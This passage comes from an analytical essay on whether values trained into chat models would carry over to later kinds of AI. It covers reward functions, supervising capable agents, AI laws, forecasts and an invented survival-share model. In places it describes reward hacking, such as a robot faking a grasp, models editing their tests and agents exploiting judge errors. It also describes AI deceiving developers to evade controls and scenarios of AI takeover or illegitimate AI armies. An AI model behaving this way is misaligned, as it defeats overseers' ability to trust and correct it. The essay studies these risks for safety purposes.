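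In this example, a developer who stopped at β = 0.2 would pass on to the agent nearly everything the judge got right. To find that point, the developer would need some other measure of true value, such as having people examine a sample of the agent's behaviour. The developer could also keep correcting the judge as the agent discovers its mistakes. Klissarov and colleagues instead kept the same scoring network throughout.

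### Byrnes on gentle and strong optimisation

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that gentle training works for chat models only because pretraining has already made them competent. An agent that starts from random weights can't do anything, so all of its behaviour has to come from reward, and gentle training would leave it "writhing around".

The invented example can express this argument in numbers. Let p be the starting probability of doing the task properly, and q the starting probability of the harmful behaviour that the judge scores twice as high. To make success about as common as failure, training has to multiply the weight on success by 1/p. Because the harmful behaviour has double the score, training multiplies its weight by the square of that, which brings it to

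q / p²

For the agent above, p is 0.1 and q is one in a million, so the result is 0.0001 and the harmful behaviour stays rare. If p were instead 10^−50, Byrnes's made-up figure for the chance that a random network writes a correct proof, the harmful behaviour would stay rare only if q were far below 10^−100. That would require a judge with almost no mistakes that an agent could find by chance.

This calculation exaggerates the danger in some respects. Real agents learn in stages, and a developer can check and correct the judge between stages. A random agent is also unlikely to find an elaborate way to deceive the judge. But some of the judge's mistakes are easy to find, and training from scratch gives an agent far more chances to find them.

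Byrnes argues that this failure is harmless now because today's reinforcement learning algorithms are weak outside a few settings. A chat model trained too hard against its judge may start printing "bean bean bean", which makes it useless but doesn't threaten anyone. He thinks a better algorithm would produce an agent that pursued the judge's mistakes competently, with long-term plans. He therefore expects a good reward function for such an agent to look like readable code, and doubts that a network trained on examples of good and bad behaviour would work. He offers no measurements to support these claims.

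Motif is some evidence against the stronger version of his claim, since a reward based on a chat model's preferences did produce a competent agent in a complex game. But he would also expect this result, because the agent was far too weak to threaten anyone and still found a way to hallucinate its goal when the researchers combined two rewards. A chat model's judgments can probably pass some values to a reward-trained agent of modest ability, but whether they could do so for a much more capable agent is an open question.

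### Language models as researchers

A chat model might have more influence if it helped design the new system. In Eureka, GPT-4 did a small piece of research by proposing designs, receiving the results of experiments and trying again.

A model that did this on a larger scale would make many choices that nobody had specified. MacAskill and Davidson point out that people often give AIs tasks without knowing exactly what they want. A manager might ask for a reward function that makes a warehouse robot fast and careful with parcels, without saying whether the robot should report its own mistakes. The research model could include a term for that or leave it out. If it had two equally promising designs, it might first try the one that people could inspect more easily. It could also warn the manager that a proposed reward function would encourage the robot to hide damage.

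Some of these contributions would disappear in later revisions. Suppose a term for honest reporting has an 80% chance of surviving each round of an automated search. After five rounds, the number Eureka used, its chance of still being there is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The term would be much more likely to last if the manager had included honest reporting in the measure of success. A research model's values are therefore most likely to last when they don't reduce the new system's performance, or when people have decided to test for them.

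A research model that behaves well may still build a system that behaves badly. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general planning a coup who tells an AI to build a new army regiment of AIs that are loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but its training doesn't forbid it to create AIs that don't, so it does what he asks. A developer who wants a model's values to reach the next generation would have to train the model to apply them to the systems it builds as well as to its own conduct.

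People would still make the largest decisions. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that AI advice might only nudge those decisions. Their example is how a company divides its computing power between alignment and making its systems more capable. Even if AIs did all the company's other work, people would probably still decide this, and market forces and the leaders' priorities would matter far more than an AI's opinion. Managers could also give a research model different instructions, retrain it, or split an objectionable project into parts so that the model never received the whole.

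The objection is strong where managers know what they want and can measure it, but weaker for details they never think about. MacAskill and Davidson expect that some changes to an AI's character could bring large benefits with almost no downside for the company. Adding a term for honest reporting to a reward function could be one such change.

### Overseeing a system of a new kind

How much this matters depends on who invents the new system. Language models may be badly suited to open-ended invention and still be good enough, at great expense, to find the design that replaces them. They wouldn't need to be right very often. If each of 16 proposals had only a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

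1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%

GPT-4's first reward functions often failed to run or worked badly, and Eureka succeeded by testing many of them. Testing a reward function in a simulator takes little compute, but testing a new way to build AI might take an enormous training run, and small-scale results might be misleading. It may be impossible to know whether language models can design one until they have either succeeded or stopped improving.

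Byrnes doubts that language models are competent enough to make a huge difference. If he is right and people invent the next kind of system without much help, few of a chat model's values will reach that system this way. If he is wrong, developers would at least have trusted chat models available when writing the new system's first reward function, and could also ask them to supervise the system.

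He gives three reasons to expect such supervision to fail. It needs a trustworthy AI to begin with, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak AI of the new kind trustworthy. The supervisor would also have to learn new ideas and options to follow what the stronger system was doing, and learning them might change its own motives in the same way. Finally, spot checks save little work when a system keeps learning. If it has spent six months planning a start-up, a supervisor can't judge one decision without knowing most of what led to it.

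Some invented figures show the size of this last problem. Suppose the supervisor needs 1,000 hours to catch up, and then six minutes to check each of 10,000 decisions. Checking them all takes

1,000 + 10,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 hours

Checking one in a thousand takes 1,001 hours. The supervisor does 0.1% of the checks and still needs half the time.

A developer could keep the supervisor from changing by starting each check from a saved copy, but that copy would know nothing about the previous six months. Learning what it needed would expose it to the same ideas that might have changed the first one. This makes Byrnes's case fairly strong for an agent that has been learning on its own for a long time. His claim that learning new ideas would corrupt a supervisor is more speculative, since people often understand a fraud in detail without wanting to commit one.

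The case is much weaker before the agent starts learning. A chat model can then read the reward function and look for ways to exploit it, without having to catch up on what the agent has learned. If Byrnes is right that a good reward function would be readable code, a chat model could also help most at this stage. He thinks the human brain's version of kindness and norm-following might amount to a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code, though even a research model with excellent values would have to work out what those lines are.

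## Specifications, expectations and laws that outlast a training method

Whoever writes the first reward function for a new kind of AI will already have opinions about how an AI should behave. Some of those opinions may come from using chat models, reading their specifications or working under a law about them. A value could reach the new system this way even if the system shares no weights, training text or judges with a chat model. But people would have to remember the value, still want it and find a way to apply it.

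### The exchange between Dickens and Davidson

MacAskill and Davidson also posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI character is a big deal*. They had mainly prepared for the objection that competition would erase the effects of today's decisions. On 23 March 2026, a commenter, Michael Dickens, raised an objection he considered more basic: today's notion of AI character is unrelated to the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doesn't believe Constitutional AI and similar methods will work on superintelligence, so he strongly doubts that a constitution's wording will determine how the long-term future goes. He agrees that character matters in the meantime. But he expects a superintelligence to control the long-term future completely, so he thinks basically all that matters before it exists is how people build it.

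Davidson replied two days later. He wrote that if people can agree on a good character for superintelligence, they can use new alignment methods to aim for it. He also argued that earlier AI will shape the world in which people build superintelligence, including its institutions and who is in control. He compared this to how people's behaviour over the last two decades has shaped today's AI.

Dickens's conclusion requires both that today's methods fail and that a target becomes worthless once the method built for it fails. Anthropic's record is some evidence against the second condition, since the company kept honesty as an aim while it replaced one training procedure with another, though all of those procedures were for language models.

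Davidson is right about targets only if someone invents a method that can give the new system a chosen character. Davidson accepts this and says that work on character would be pointless if alignment were completely hopeless. The description of that character also has to make sense for the new system, and the system's developers have to want what it describes.

Today's work must also change what those developers choose. A team in 2036 could decide on its own that its agent shouldn't deceive people, in which case the same decision in 2026 would have contributed nothing. Earlier work is more likely to matter for questions that a busy team might never ask, such as whether an AI that obeys the law may build another AI that doesn't. But a new team is also more likely to overlook such details in an old specification.

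Davidson's point about the surrounding world depends mainly on timing. If chat models advise governments and companies for ten years before a new paradigm arrives, they could have a large effect on the people who build it, but if a small team develops it next year, the models will have had little time to influence anyone. Their effect could also be harmful, because people who have spent years with trustworthy chat models might trust a reward-trained agent that hasn't earned it.

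This kind of influence differs from inheritance. An honest chat model might persuade a government to delay a dangerous project, which would be a great benefit, but the delay wouldn't make the eventual system honest.

MacAskill and Davidson claim only that a lasting effect on the nature of superintelligence is possible, which is less than Dickens's objection might suggest. If there is such an effect, they write, writing a constitution is "like writing instructions to god". In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill describes the mechanism as precedent, meaning that how people design AI character now could influence how they design it later. Neither the paper nor the interview includes an estimate of how likely this is.

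### Targets that a new method could use

Some targets would be easier to carry over to a new training method than others. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that a preference against AIs holding power might be easier to instil than a preference for one very specific outcome. They also favour targets that work when training only partly succeeds, such as several independent safety traits, so that the failure of one trait need not be a catastrophe.

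MacAskill's proposal to make AIs averse to risk is a good example, because it doesn't depend on language. He told Wiblin to imagine an AI with a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth about $1 quadrillion. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than $500 trillion to make it prefer a peaceful deal. A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. Suppose, as an illustration, that it values an amount x at

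u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/c)

where c is $1 billion. Taking over the world is then worth almost exactly 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and an even chance of each is worth 0.5. A guaranteed payment is worth the same when

x = c · ln 2 ≈ $693 million

A developer could put this curve in the reward function of an agent that was never trained on text. The agent might still learn motives that differ from its reward, and it would need a reason to believe that people would pay. But the target would survive the change of method almost unchanged.

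Most of a constitution is much harder to reduce to a formula, and people don't agree on what it should contain. Another commenter, Michael Townsend, pointed out that training AIs to be ethical might increase the risk of misalignment, while training them to be obedient increases the risk of misuse. He thinks anyone unsure which is better should expect less benefit from influencing AI character. Davidson accepts that the trade-off is real and sees it as a reason for more work. The disagreement also means that a future developer choosing which values to carry over may find several incompatible targets and pick whichever suits the business.

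### Whether an AI without a persona has a character

Readers in a separate online discussion objected to the word "character". They argued that the paper defines it so broadly that "values" or "goals" would work as well, but that its examples are human traits such as honesty and obedience. Character training also assumes that an AI will generalise such traits roughly as people do. That is reasonable for a system that imitates a persona, but the paper gives little reason to expect it of AI in general.

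A system without a persona can still meet the paper's definition, which requires only stable dispositions to behave in certain ways. A delivery robot that always reports the damage it causes has such a disposition. If an AI generalised in a strange but predictable way, people could describe that behaviour too, probably in ordinary language.

The objection is much stronger when applied to how specifications work. Human text links honesty with fairness and kindness, so training a chat model on a few hundred refusals of one kind can make it safer in general, as the Mistral experiment found. An agent that learns only from reward has no comparable link between reporting damage and being gentle with parcels, so its developer would have to reward each of them.

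A specification for chat models can therefore leave a great deal to the model's understanding of people. The robot constitutions show a drawback of this approach, since the short appeal to the idea of a good person depended far more on the judge's own outlook than the longest list of specific rules did. Developers who want their specification to be useful for AI built in another way should describe the conduct they want in specific situations as well as the traits behind it.

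### The path-dependence arguments

MacAskill and Davidson give several reasons why early choices about AI character might last. They wrote about AI in general, but some of their reasons depend heavily on the later system being a chat model.

**Public expectations.** People don't yet have firm expectations of AI, and MacAskill and Davidson think more than one outcome could be stable. Users might come to expect ethical commitments and be horrified when an AI helps someone do wrong. They might instead see AI as an extension of the user's will and find it natural for an AI to help with anything legal. Companies would build for whichever expectation prevailed.

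Customers who are used to assistants that refuse to help with fraud might demand the same of any AI that takes instructions, even if it is built differently. But they formed that expectation by talking to assistants, and an agent that controls a power grid or designs chips may never deal with the public. Its buyers may judge it as they would any other industrial equipment.

MacAskill and Davidson cite nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition as technologies about which public attitudes changed greatly. These cases show that opinion can be influenced before it settles, but also that it can change after a technology is established, which makes public opinion a less reliable way to preserve a value.

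**Staff habits.** Employees resist giving up old practices, so a company that has always published a specification and tested its models against it may keep doing so when it switches to a new kind of AI. This holds however the AI works, but it depends on who builds it. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are new companies, so they have no long-standing practices to keep. Ineffable's cofounders from DeepMind will have brought habits with them, but mostly from building game-playing agents, which nobody trained to have a character.

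**Collected data.** Of the reasons the values might survive, this one depends most on the later system's design. Conversations and ranked answers suit a network that learns from text. An agent without language can't imitate them, although a chat model trained on them could judge the agent's behavior. The situations in the data may stay useful longer than the wording. A developer could rebuild a written dilemma about reporting an accident as a scene in a simulator, much as Chen and colleagues paired safe and dangerous versions of the same movement.

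**Customisation and personal ties.** Companies might face criticism for letting customers remove a model's ethical constraints by fine-tuning, or the practice might become widely accepted. Whichever norm develops could also apply to deleting a guardrail from a planner's cost function, if outsiders could detect the deletion. MacAskill and Davidson also expect people to form close relationships with AI advisers and friends that will influence their ethical views. This influence requires today's AIs to be good at conversation, but it doesn't depend on how later AIs are built.

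Chat models may help develop their successors, and that help can influence any kind of system, within the limits that the models' managers set.

MacAskill and Davidson think path dependence is even clearer for regulation. A law can bind companies that didn't exist when it passed, regardless of their staff's habits. Its effect on a new AI paradigm depends on which systems its definitions cover.

Governments may also preserve some values for their own reasons. MacAskill and Davidson note that the US government won't want an AI that would ever try to overthrow it, and that Chinese leaders won't want other countries' military AIs to help overthrow the Communist Party. They propose "compromise alignment", in which developers find out early what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept and, ideally, let those groups verify that the AIs comply. Officials would want such a rule for a reward-trained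 agent as much as for a chat model, but they have no comparable interest in whether an AI gives a user candid feedback on a poem.

### How preference learning moved from games to language

AI has already been through one such shift, in the opposite direction. In 2017, reinforcement learning in games and simulators was among the most prominent approaches to building capable AI. That year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a reward function.

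People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the clip that looked better. A network learned to assign rewards that would explain those choices, using the same formula as Motif, with each clip's total predicted reward in place of a message's score. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn the predicted reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

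The formula doesn't require videos or human judges. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to passages of text written by GPT-2, an early language model. By 2022 it was a standard part of turning language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Motif later applied the formula to a game again, with a chat model instead of people making the comparisons.

Several people moved to language models along with the method. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers. Amodei and Brown later helped found Anthropic, and Leike led alignment research at OpenAI.

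Some problems also carried over to chat models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used a cleaning robot to explain reward hacking and the difficulty of supervising work that people can't fully check. Researchers now use the same terms for chat models that edit the tests they are supposed to pass. In the preference experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. An assistant that writes a convincing but wrong answer exploits its judge in the same way.

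The trained networks did not carry over to chat models, none of which contains the backflipping robot's weights or the network that scored its clips. The goals didn't carry over either, since chat assistants aren't meant to do backflips. The 2017 agents had no character, so their history isn't evidence of whether a character would survive a change in training method.

An accident during the 2019 work showed that the method itself supplies no values. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Evaluators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. Preference learning can carry a value into a new kind of system only if the people or models making the comparisons already hold that value.

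If developers went back from language models to agents trained without human data, they would also lose part of the current method, the drift penalty. The penalty is useful for a chat model because the starting model already writes sensible text, but it would only keep an agent that starts with random weights behaving randomly.

This history partly supports Davidson's argument about targets. Researchers carried a way of expressing human wishes, and a list of ways it can fail, into a very different kind of system. But the transfer took about five years and relied on some of the same people working on both kinds of system. A company with different staff and less time might not do the same.

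### Whether AI laws would cover an agent without language

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of "general-purpose" AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines help identify such models by two tests: whether training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, and whether the model can generate language or can generate images or video from text. An agent that outputs only movements would fail the second test however much computing power its developer used.

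A reward-trained agent might still count as general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that models outside the Commission's two criteria may qualify if they show "significant generality", a term the guidelines leave undefined. Conversely, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a language model can meet both criteria and still be exempt because its developer trained it for a narrow task. There would be a good case for calling an agent general if it could run both a factory and a laboratory, but the Commission would have to make that case without its usual criteria.

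World models fit the wording awkwardly for the same reason. V-JEPA 2 predicts sets of numbers, not language or video. Other world models predict video, but from a robot's movements rather than from text. World Labs' Atlas accepts text and would fit more easily.

The Commission can revise its guidelines, and has already changed them once. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that a draft set the threshold at 10^22 operations, and predicts further changes as technology develops. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. The Commission includes loss of control over a model among these risks. That concern would apply to a reward-trained agent at least as much as to a chat model, but the duties would apply to the agent only if it counted as general-purpose.

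California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to a "frontier model", which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Neither definition mentions language. The operations include any later reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work out of pretraining.

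The phrase "trained on a broad data set" is the most likely to cause a dispute, because a reward-only agent generates its experience as it learns. Its developer could argue that there was never a data set, and a regulator could answer that ten billion varied experiences count as a broad one. The law also doesn't specify whether the computing power used to run the simulator counts as training, which could decide whether some agents reach 10^26 operations.

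New York's RAISE Act started with broader wording. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* quotes an earlier version that covered an "artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it was a foundation model. The model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment replacing this definition with California's. This made the two states' laws consistent but made it less certain that New York's would cover an agent without language.

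| Rule | Computing power used in training | What else the model must be | A reward-only agent that produces no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 operations | Able to generate language, or images or video from text | Fails the usual test; could qualify through "significant generality" |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | Over 10^25 | A general-purpose model | Covered only if it counts as general-purpose |
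| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | A foundation model | Arguable; depends on "broad data set" |
| New York, before the amendment | Over 10^26, costing over $100 million | Any AI model | Covered |
| New York, as amended | Over 10^26 | A foundation model | Arguable, as in California |

A start-up could also escape most of the state requirements because its revenue is too low. In both states, only a "large" developer, one whose revenue including its affiliates was above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a company that had raised a billion dollars but sold nothing could train an enormous agent without publishing one. It would have only the lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic facts about the model, including which languages it supports.

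The laws also require much less than a constitution does, since neither state requires a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. But some of their definitions describe conduct that a chat model's constitution would forbid. Developers in California must report when a frontier model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. An agent without language could both deceive its developer and evade control, for instance by interfering with a camera. The law would then still address a concern that chat-model developers share, but it would require developers to report the failure rather than to prevent it through training.

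Lawmakers expect to update these definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change "frontier model" and the two definitions of a covered developer. This review does not include "foundation model", although that term is the most likely to exclude a new paradigm. The department can only advise. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for a yearly report from 2028 that can recommend changes to any part of the law.

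## How likely a shift is and how much would survive it

How much any of these routes matters depends on whether the first transformative AI descends from a language model. Researchers and forecasters have apparently never answered that question, but they have answered several close to it. Most of their answers concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A system could meet that standard before or after it transformed society.

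### Surveys and forecasting questions

In the best-known survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) polled 475 people, most of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's doubts about language models.

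Both reports overinterpret the survey. It asked about current approaches to AI in general, and only whether scaling them up would be enough to reach AGI. Someone who expects a language model with a better memory to become AGI would also have called scaling alone unlikely to work.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who work mostly at Google DeepMind, also report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe won't reach human-level AGI. But they separate "evolutions" of that recipe from true paradigm shifts, a distinction the survey question lacks. Evolutions are additions that many researchers are already working on, such as near-unlimited context and continual learning. Their examples of possible shifts include pretraining by reinforcement learning, explicit world models and computing with analog hardware.

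An evolved language model could keep its parent's weights and much of its character, while a system pretrained by reinforcement learning might have neither. The 76% therefore includes an unknown number of people who expect changes that would preserve most of the ways a new system could inherit values. Genewein and colleagues consider true shifts nearly impossible to predict and don't estimate their probability.

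Another survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), found most respondents sceptical that current systems count as intelligent. We can't infer from their opinion of existing systems what will replace them.

Forecasting sites have narrower questions. Barnett's question on Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, asked about the broadest category, and in October 2024 the combined estimate from 267 forecasters was a 95% chance of yes. AlphaZero and V-JEPA 2 use deep learning too, so the answer could be yes even if values were completely reset.

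On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51% at the start of February 2026 and at 44% three weeks later. Even a stable figure would be hard to use, because the rules would count a transformer trained from random weights by reward alone as a yes, and a chat model converted mostly to state-space layers as a no, even if it kept its whole character. The rules of another Manifold question, *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters*, likewise exclude any system distilled from a language model into a different architecture.

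Two other Manifold questions show how much the wording matters. In June 2025, traders gave 74% to *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, which is about whether any language model could reach AGI with all the world's computing power. In May 2026, they gave 19% to *Will tweaking current Large Language Models* lead to AGI, but that question closes in 2030, so someone who expects language models to reach AGI in 2033 should bet against it.

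The most direct estimate comes from an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes online. Assuming AGI arrives before 2035, the researcher thought it about 65% likely that language models would have scaled to AGI or to the full automation of AI research. The estimate counts models that start as language models and then learn from reward as agents. For superintelligence, the researcher's estimate was about 30%. The researcher warned that the 65% wasn't well considered, but had trouble imagining revising it above 90% or below 30%.

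The gap between 65% and 30% matters more than either number, because a language model might be the first AI to transform society and then automate AI research and design a successor that works differently. Values chosen for chat models could survive in the first system and be lost in its successor.

Opinion also varies between communities. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence, which seems inconsistent with the academics' answers to the AAAI survey. Neither group has a track record of predicting paradigm shifts, so past accuracy can't show which to trust.

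### Why a date does not settle the paradigm

People publish many more forecasts of when AGI will arrive than of how it will work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI by 2050, if it comes this century. The definition of AGI covers how well a system does professional work and what it costs to run, so a language model and an agent never trained on text could both meet it.

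A simple calculation shows why such a date can't identify the paradigm. Suppose that language models reach AGI at a rate of h_L per year, and that a rival kind of system does so at a rate of h_R. Then

median wait = ln 2 / (h_L + h_R)

chance that the rival comes first = h_R / (h_L + h_R)

If h_L is 0.05 and h_R is 0.02, the median wait is about ten years and the rival wins 29% of the time. Swapping the two rates leaves the median wait unchanged but raises the rival's chance of winning to 71%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the timing and still disagree sharply about whether today's values will last.

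Dates do have some bearing on the question, because a later arrival leaves more time for somebody to invent something else. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t. The usual form of the rule is

chance of a new paradigm within x years = x / (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old. By this rule, an equally important advance has a 25% chance of appearing within three years, a 50% chance within nine, and about a 73% chance by 2050. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

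This estimate is very rough. It uses the age of one invention as its only evidence, and it gives the chance that a new paradigm appears, which is higher than the chance that the new paradigm produces the first transformative AI. The new design might also include a language model. But the calculation is still a reply to people who dismiss the problem because they think AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away.

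Astral Codex Ten also expects leading companies to avoid new paradigms as long as language models keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try the proposals already available and quickly give the best one a huge amount of computing power. That would be relatively good for inheritance, since those companies already work with specifications. But newcomers needn't wait for progress to stop. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs both raised money while language models were still improving.

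In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. ("SWE" means software engineering.) In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put full automation at around 2030 or 2031. An early date makes it more likely that language models do the automating, but it could also bring the next paradigm sooner, because the automated researchers might discover it.

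### The 2026 results and the case for a ceiling

The case for a shift is strongest if language models are about to stop improving, and this year's results make that hard to believe:

- **Long tasks.** METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, released the previous August, though METR later lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond which it considers its present tasks unreliable.
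- **Research mathematics.** FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.
- **Unfamiliar environments.** ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test gives 0.5% as the best score at its release in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the foundation reports 62.7% under its standard conditions.

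Some predictions of a ceiling now look weaker as a result. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, saying in response to the AAAI report that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense had plateaued". That may have been true if he meant training larger models on more text, because much of the later improvement came from other sources, but it was wrong if he meant progress in general. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used.

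High-quality text may run out later this decade, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could replace it with data their systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. A language model trained this way for long enough would have gone through a paradigm shift, even though nobody had replaced it. Continued progress is therefore weaker evidence that the values given to chat models would survive.

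The sceptics' better arguments are about what benchmarks leave out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether the present trend will continue from whether it leads to AGI at all. A model could keep improving for years at everything we test and still lack something AGI requires. LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of the world.

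Byrnes thinks language models lack the open-ended learning by which people build new sciences. A model's weights don't change as it works, so it has to hold new ideas in its context, the text in front of it. He thinks even a very long context can't replace knowledge stored in the weights.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 the same day, with software that used OpenAI's features for managing its context. Better note-keeping can therefore make up for much of what the weights don't learn. But mastering a new environment is a much smaller job than founding a science, so Byrnes could accept this result without changing his mind.

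Another reply to Byrnes is that a million copies of one model could each collect a week's experience, and developers could train the next model on the results. Human knowledge, too, accumulates more across generations than within a lifetime. His worry that errors would build up seems right in fields where nobody can tell mistakes from discoveries, but mathematicians and programmers often can tell them apart.

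The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list for 2026 fit this pattern. They include a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks. Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check. Greenblatt expects that by the end of 2026 AIs will be able to do software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the work is easy to verify and needs few new ideas. He forecasts much slower progress towards automating research as a whole.

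The evidence from 2026 therefore raises the odds that the first transformative AI will descend from a language model, especially if it arrives soon. It is much weaker evidence about the system after that, or about what will happen if progress on work that can't be checked is slow.

### A model of the survival share

We can combine the odds of each kind of system with the chance that a value would reach it. Call the result the survival share, S, the estimated probability that a particular value choice still shapes transformative AI:

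S = Σ p · s

Here p is the probability that transformative AI is of a given type, s is the chance that the value survives in that type, and the sum runs over the types. To find s, suppose that each inheritance route has a chance a of carrying the value into the system strongly enough to affect its behaviour. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the value is lost only when all of them fail:

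s = 1 − Π (1 − a)

The symbol Π means that we multiply the chances of failure together.

This example uses only three types of system. In a language-model descendant, a network trained on human text still makes the decisions. A hybrid contains such a network, but a planner or a part trained by reward makes the decisions. The third type learns from no human text. No one has measured the real figures, so all the numbers in the table are invented.

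| Type of system | p | Weights | Text | Judges and designers | Documents | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model descendant | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Hybrid | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| No human text | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

"Documents" covers specifications, laws and the expectations that people form from them. For a language-model descendant, the calculation is

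s = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.73

Weighting each type by its probability gives

S = 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.54 + 0.15 × 0.24 ≈ 0.61

Someone who expected a shift might use probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 instead, which would make S about 0.39. This reader gives a system with no human text four times the probability that the first reader did, but S falls by only about a third because judges and documents could still influence such a system.

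The model applies to one value at a time, because some values are more likely than others to survive by the same route. For example, accepting shutdown should be more likely to survive through documents than giving candid feedback on poems. "Survives" also covers very different degrees of influence, from a system that shares the developer's idea of honesty to one that only avoids a few kinds of lie.

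### When the routes fail together

The formula for s assumes that failure on one route doesn't make failure on the others more likely. That is doubtful, because if a company's leaders decide that refusing customers' requests is bad for business, they can start from weights that never learned to refuse, leave refusals out of the training text, tell the judge to ignore them, and rewrite the specification.

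Suppose, for illustration, that the builders of the new system have a 50% chance of wanting the value. If they don't want it, every route fails. If they do, each route works twice as often as before, so its overall chance is unchanged. For a language-model descendant, the figures become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and

s = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49

The survival chance has dropped from 0.73 to 0.49, although no route has become less reliable on its own.

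In the extreme case of complete overlap, the weaker routes succeed only when the strongest one does, so s equals the largest a for each type. The table gives S under all three assumptions.

| How the routes are related | Descendant most likely (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | No human text most likely (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| All depend on the builders wanting the value | 0.43 | 0.31 |
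| Complete overlap | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Going from independent routes to complete overlap lowers the first figure by 0.30, while changing the odds of a shift and keeping the routes independent lowers it by 0.22. With these inputs, overlap affects the figure at least as much as the odds of a shift do, though people argue far more about the shift.

The routes probably overlap partly. Some are outside the builders' control, as when a company trains on web pages full of another company's constitution, or when a regulator requires something the company would rather leave out. Others share more than one weakness. For example, a chat model with a hidden flaw could write bad training text and also miss the flaw when judging its successor. A second judge of the same kind would then add less protection than a law or a judge from a different developer.

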